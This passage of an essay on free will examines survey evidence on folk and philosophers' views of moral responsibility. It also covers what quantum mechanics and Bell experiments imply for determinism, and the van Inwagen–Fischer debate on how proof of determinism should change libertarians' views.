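A much larger study, Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues' *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (2019), surveyed 5,268 people in twenty countries and sixteen languages. Participants tended to hold a particular wrongdoer responsible both when he lacked alternatives and when he was not the source of what he did. So the split between general questions and particular wrongdoers seems to extend well beyond Utah.

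Hannikainen and colleagues also found that American, European and Middle Eastern participants saw more freedom and control in a wrongdoer who was the ultimate source of his act, and blamed and punished him more. Asian participants gave little weight to whether he was the source. If concern with being the source of one's acts varies between cultures, Strawson's description of what people in general believe may fit some populations better than others. The study also gives Strawson some support, because across cultures, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to see free will as incompatible with determinism.

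### Fred, JoJo and self-creation

Everything so far concerns determinism, which Strawson calls irrelevant to his argument. He needs people to accept the self-creation requirement, and two of the studies come close to testing it.

In the story of the twins, Fred's values came entirely from his genes and his upbringing by the Jerksons, and the story stresses that he would have been honest if the other family had raised him. The self-creation requirement implies that he is not to blame, but 21 of 35 people blamed him. A larger share excused Fred than excused Jeremy, perhaps because Fred's upbringing troubled people, or perhaps because keeping a wallet seems less serious than robbing a bank.

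The second study, David Faraci and David Shoemaker's *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010), tested Wolf's intuition about JoJo, the dictator's son. Participants thought JoJo less blameworthy than a similar wrongdoer without his upbringing, but still blameworthy. A strict believer in the self-creation requirement would have excused both men equally, since neither created himself, and someone who thought JoJo's history irrelevant would have blamed both equally.

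JoJo's upbringing gave him values he had not chosen and left him unable to see what was wrong with them. The experiment does not show which of these led people to blame him less, so the reduction in blame does not show that people accept a weaker form of the requirement.

To keep the two apart, a direct test would describe two people who do the same wrong from the same values, with the same understanding of why it is wrong, only one of whom had deliberately made himself that way. It would then ask participants whether each deserves to suffer even if no good would come of it. None of the studies described here did this. In some pilot studies, Nahmias and colleagues asked whether people in their stories deserved reward or punishment, and the answers matched those about responsibility. But someone can think that Jeremy deserves prison partly because prison deters robbers, so the pilots did not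 isolate basic desert either.

Strawson could also say that first reactions are poor evidence of what people believe. He described the requirement as "semi-dormant" in common thought, which suggests that people find it only when they think hard, and a five-minute questionnaire may not prompt that much thought. But this reply makes it difficult to say what would count against him. If people accept the requirement only after hearing an argument for it, the argument may have persuaded them of something new.

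### What a majority would prove

Even if better studies showed beyond doubt that most people are compatibilists, it would not follow that compatibilism is true. Nichols and Knobe draw a comparison with judgments of probability, where people often reason badly. Many psychologists think the fault in these cases lies in people's standards, not in how they apply them. Ordinary standards for blame could be faulty in the same way.

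Nahmias and colleagues make a more modest claim. Incompatibilists think responsibility requires more than compatibilists do, such as undetermined choices in the right place or a special kind of causation. Nahmias and colleagues think anyone who requires more should give a reason, and that it would have been a good reason if everybody already agreed. If everybody does not, incompatibilists have to rely on arguments such as van Inwagen's. The premises of those arguments do not depend on how many people accept them, but they do depend on intuitions about cases, and surveys can help us judge how far to trust those intuitions. If people blame Bill only when they are angry, we have less reason to treat their verdict as evidence about responsibility.

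Surveys threaten the Basic Argument less than they threaten most arguments, because Strawson's conclusion that nobody has a certain kind of responsibility would stand even if no one had ever believed in that kind. But he also says that most people have this kind in mind when they think about justice. This second claim makes the conclusion disturbing, and surveys could show that the claim is false. Knobe says it would be foolish to think experiments could solve the problem of free will by themselves, though he thinks they help explain why we find it a problem.

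### What philosophers think

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. The first survey had 931 respondents from leading departments, and the second had about 1,800 from a wider group. The figures include respondents who only leaned towards a view.

| Answer to the question about free will | 2009 | 2020 |
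|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59% | 59% |
| Libertarianism | 14% | 19% |
| No free will | 12% | 11% |

The rest said, for example, that the question was unclear or that they were undecided. Like the surveys of students, these results show what people believe, not whether they are right, although agreement among people who know the arguments is better evidence than agreement among people who don't. That agreement also counts against the idea that reflection reliably leads to incompatibilism.

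The question was about free will, not moral responsibility, so it is a poor guide to what philosophers think about desert. None of the answers clearly fits a semicompatibilist like Fischer, and "no free will" covers both hard determinists and sceptics like Pereboom. Strawson says many compatibilists agree with him that nobody is ultimately responsible, so the 59 per cent who chose compatibilism cannot all be counted as rejecting the Basic Argument.

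## What physics says about determinism, and who would have to change their mind

Philosophers argue about what would follow from determinism without knowing whether it is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also disagree about whether anyone could know. The best evidence comes from quantum mechanics, the physics of matter at the smallest scales.

### What quantum mechanics leaves open

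According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quantum mechanics is one of the best prospects for a deterministic theory, so the popular story that it refuted determinism about a century ago is partly mistaken. Its basic law, the Schrödinger equation, describes how a system's wavefunction (the mathematical description of its state) changes over time, and physicists normally take that change to be deterministic. If chance enters, it does so when someone makes a measurement. The wavefunction of an unobserved particle can spread over many positions, but a detector finds the particle in only one, and physicists can generally predict only the probability of each result.

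Interpretations of quantum mechanics differ about what happens at that point. *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports a survey in which the journal *Nature* asked researchers which interpretation they preferred. More than 1,100 replied, most of them physicists.

| Interpretation | What happens in a measurement | Does the past settle the result? | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
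| Copenhagen | A property with no definite value acquires one | No, on the usual reading | 36% |
| Epistemic | The observer's information changes | The interpretation leaves this open | 17% |
| Many worlds | The universe branches, and each result occurs in some branch | Yes, because the past settles that all the branches occur | 15% |
| Bohm's theory | The observer finds a particle that was already on a definite path | Yes | 7% |
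| Spontaneous collapse | The wavefunction collapses by itself, at random | No | 4% |

So about 22 per cent preferred a deterministic interpretation. Many worlds is deterministic in an unusual way. The past and the laws allow only one future, but that future can contain different outcomes of the same choice. If a quantum event in your brain settled what you did on the steps of the shop, one later version of you bought the cake and another gave the money away.

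These figures are a weak guide to the truth. Only 24 per cent of the respondents thought their preferred interpretation was correct, and Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can't Agree on Anything* quotes the philosopher Tim Maudlin complaining that some of the survey's categories were misleading. Science News' *Poll of quantum physicists shows agreement, disagreement and something in between* describes an older poll in which 64 per cent of respondents called randomness a fundamental concept in nature and nobody preferred Bohm's theory. Quantum mechanics also leaves out gravity, and three quarters of the respondents to the *Nature* survey expect a more complete theory to replace it. That theory could be deterministic or indeterministic.

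### What Bell's experiments rule out

In the 1960s the physicist John Bell found a way to test one sort of deterministic theory. A simplified version of his reasoning involves two physicists, far apart, who each receive one of a pair of linked particles. Each physicist chooses between two measurements, and every measurement gives +1 or −1. Suppose the particles already carry an answer to each possible measurement, and that neither physicist's choice can affect the other's particle. Then each pair carries four numbers, A and A′ for the first physicist's two measurements and B and B′ for the second's. Now consider this sum:

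AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

Since B and B′ are each +1 or −1, one bracket is 0 and the other is +2 or −2. The sum is therefore +2 or −2 for every pair, so its average over many pairs can't be more than 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages up to about 2.83, and experimenters have found averages well above 2.

At least one of the assumptions must therefore be false. In Bohm's theory, measuring one particle can affect the other instantly, which is hard to reconcile with Einstein's special theory of relativity. In the many-worlds interpretation, no measurement has only one result. The reasoning also assumes that what the physicists choose to measure has nothing to do with the numbers the particles carry. A determinist could deny this, but would then have to explain why the choices and the numbers match up in the right way in every experiment. Bell experiments rule out a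 world in which settled answers and purely local influences explain everything, but they leave other deterministic worlds open.

### From particles to choices

Even if determinism is false because atoms decay by chance, it doesn't follow that you could have given your ten pounds to the collector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Ted Honderich's view that, however particles behave, we would still have "determinism-where-it-matters", in our choices and in the electrochemical activity of our brains.

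One reason to think so is that chance events tend to average out. When God replayed Alice's choice, the share of replays in which she lied settled down over many replays, and the same averaging applies to particles. If each of a trillion particles has an even chance of going left or right, the share going left will typically differ from one half by about half a millionth.

But chance events don't always average out. In Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment, a device releases poison if it detects a single random radioactive decay, so that one event settles whether a cat lives or dies. A brain might amplify small events too, perhaps when somebody is torn between two options, as Kane's theory requires. Whether brains do this is a question for neuroscience, so physicists could refute determinism without showing that anyone makes the undetermined choices libertarians need.

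Some libertarians also question whether deterministic physics would make human behaviour determined. Todd and Rabern's *Resisting the Epistemic Argument for Compatibilism* describes the view that human behaviour has laws of its own, which the laws of physics don't fix. This is harder to believe, because if deterministic laws covered every particle in your body, they would settle whether your hand went to the tin or the till. These libertarians have to say that the laws of physics don't fully govern what happens inside a human being.

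Neuroscientists have used brain scans to predict simple choices, such as which of two buttons someone will press, more often than they could by guessing. This doesn't settle the matter either. If the predictions are right 60 per cent of the time, the scans may have missed something that determined the other cases, or picked up a leaning that left the choice open. Such a leaning is compatible with O'Connor's view that he is free to stay at home even when he will probably go to the pub. Pressing a button for no particular reason is also a poor model of choosing between pleasing a friend and relieving a stranger's hunger.

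### Can anyone refute determinism?

Strawson wrote in 1994 that determinism is "unfalsifiable", and that we have no more reason to think it false than true. He argued against libertarians that if responsibility requires determinism to be false, we can never know whether anyone is responsible.

He is right that no experiment could refute the bare thesis of determinism. However irregular a series of results is, some possible deterministic law would produce it. Bohm's theory is more than a bare possibility, because it is detailed and gives broadly the same predictions as its indeterministic rivals. But indeterminism is just as hard to refute. Even if every prediction ever made came true, the laws might still give each outcome a probability slightly below 100 per cent.

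Evidence can still favour one side. Physicists can test particular deterministic theories, as they did in Bell experiments. In 2025 a group studying quantum tunnelling, in which particles get through barriers they could not cross in classical physics, argued that the speeds they measured did not fit Bohm's theory. Evidence for chance is possible too. Spontaneous collapse theories modify the Schrödinger equation, and experimenters have looked for signs of the modification without finding any. If they found some, we would have much more reason to doubt determinism.

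So Strawson's remark is roughly fair as a description of the present evidence but too strong as a claim about all possible evidence.

### If physicists settled it tomorrow

The table lists what people who hold each position would have to change if physicists settled whether determinism is true, for human choices as well as particles.

| Position | If physicists established determinism | If they refuted it |
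|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | Nothing | Usually nothing, unless chance turned out to disrupt people's control |
| Libertarianism | They would have to give up either responsibility or incompatibilism | Nothing |
| Hard determinism | Nothing | They would have to accept that people may be responsible, or find a new argument that they aren't |
| Hard incompatibilism | Nothing | Nothing, unless the discovery included agent causation |
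| Impossibilism | Nothing | Nothing |

Most philosophers are neither libertarians nor hard determinists, so they could learn whether determinism is true without changing their verdict on whether people are responsible, although some would change their reasons. Pereboom would need only his argument against compatibilists if determinism were true, and only his arguments about chance and agent causation if it were false.

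### Van Inwagen's change of mind

Learning that determinism is true would pose a real problem for libertarians. Van Inwagen said in 1983 that he would then become a compatibilist. He would probably give up Beta, the transfer rule in his Consequence Argument. He had accepted Beta by reflection alone, but he thought science could overturn beliefs of that sort. He did not expect determinism to be shown true. Audi (1986), in *van Inwagen, An Essay on Free Will*, reports van Inwagen's view that there were no good arguments for determinism and some rather good ones against it.

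In his chapter of Timpe and Speak's *Free Will and Theism* (2016), Fischer argues that this policy makes no sense. If van Inwagen had no reason to reject Beta, he would be rejecting it merely to avoid a conclusion he disliked. If he did have a reason, the physicists could only have revealed a fault that was already there, so Fischer says van Inwagen should "bring it home" and become a compatibilist now.

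Cain (2019), in *Free Will, Resiliency and Flip-flopping*, replies with an example about tiles. You see many tiles laid out in a rectangle with more than one row and more than one column. You have worked out that 421 is a prime number, so you conclude without counting that there aren't 421 tiles. If careful people counted them and got 421, you would decide that your arithmetic was wrong. But you have no reason to doubt your arithmetic now, when nobody has counted.

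Some invented numbers show why such a policy can be reasonable. Imagine a libertarian who is 95 per cent sure that people are responsible and 90 per cent sure of incompatibilism, and who treats these as independent questions. If both beliefs are true, determinism is false. Suppose determinism is equally likely in each of the other cases. Once she learns that it is true, three possibilities remain, with these weights:

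- People are responsible and compatibilism is true: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095
- Nobody is responsible and incompatibilism is true: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045
- Nobody is responsible and compatibilism is true: 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

The first possibility has about 66 per cent of the total weight, so she should now lean towards compatibilism, even though nobody has found a flaw in her old argument. Her earlier confidence in incompatibilism was still reasonable. If we swap the starting figures, so that she is surer of incompatibilism than of responsibility, she should probably become a hard determinist instead.

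Fischer is wrong that van Inwagen must already have a reason to give up Beta. His better objection is that nobody can check by observation that people are responsible, the way they can count tiles, and he doesn't see why van Inwagen should be surer of this than of Beta. Van Inwagen also admits that some discoveries would change his mind about freedom. If we learned that Martians had put a device in everyone's brain at birth that caused all their decisions, he says, we should conclude that nobody has free will. If he became a compatibilist, he would have to explain why the Martian device takes away freedom and ordinary causes don't. Compatibilists who give the soft-line reply to manipulation arguments are still looking for a difference of this kind.

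Another worry is that someone can't really believe incompatibilism now if they would drop it on learning that determinism is true. Todd and Rabern answer with the example of an atheist who thinks that God could not exist alongside evil. If she learned that God exists, she would conclude that her argument had gone wrong somewhere, not that there had never been any evil. Yet until then she sincerely believes that God and evil are incompatible.

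### Evidence, or a wish?

Fischer thinks his own view of responsibility would survive the discovery that determinism is true. He imagines waking up to a newspaper headline announcing that the laws of nature give every outcome a probability of 100 per cent. He finds it implausible that we should then stop seeing ourselves as persons who can fairly resent and thank one another. An incompatibilist can answer that the difference between 99 and 100 per cent matters because at 100 per cent only one future is possible. But this answer helps only if responsibility requires more than one possible future, which Fischer denies.

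Steward thinks Fischer gives up too much for this advantage of his theory, because it leaves our freedom to do otherwise undefended. People in earthquake zones don't spend a fortune protecting their houses against a quake far stronger than any that is likely to happen, and she thinks a proof of determinism is just as unlikely. Her comparison depends on how unlikely such a proof is. She argues that our experience of acting is strong evidence against determinism, but about a fifth of the researchers who answered *Nature*'s survey prefer theories on which determinism is true. That share doesn't measure the probability of determinism, but it makes "vanishingly unlikely" hard to accept. In any case, a theory isn't more likely to be true because it protects something we value.

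David Lewis tried to turn a similar thought into a proof. He argued that we know we are sometimes free, and we don't know whether determinism is true. So for all we know, we are both free and determined, and therefore it is possible to be both. Todd and Rabern object that "for all we know" has two meanings. People who have never checked the proof of Fermat's last theorem can't be certain it is true, but it doesn't follow that it could have been false. To show that being both free and determined is possible, we would need to know that the idea would still make sense after perfect reflection, and incompatibilists deny that it would.

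Cain makes the same point about Fischer's headline. An early chemist who believed that water is H₂O might have worried that other scientists would prove her theory wrong, but not that the seas would disappear. Likewise, if we are sure that we would still be responsible after reading the headline, this shows how firmly we believe in responsibility, not that responsibility is compatible with determinism. Van Inwagen has the same confidence and is not a compatibilist.

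Fischer could say that his reaction to the headline is a direct judgement about people in a deterministic world, and so counts as evidence just as our judgements about Plum or Ernie do. That seems fair, but it is only one more intuition to weigh against the others, and it leaves open which kind of responsibility survives. Like Fischer, Pereboom would go on asking his friends to explain themselves after reading the headline, but he would still deny that they deserve to suffer.

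Galen Strawson's view shares this advantage with Fischer's. Strawson could read the headline, or one announcing the opposite, and still believe that nobody is ultimately responsible. Neither view makes our responsibility depend on a discovery in physics, so the wish to avoid that dependence can't help us choose between them.
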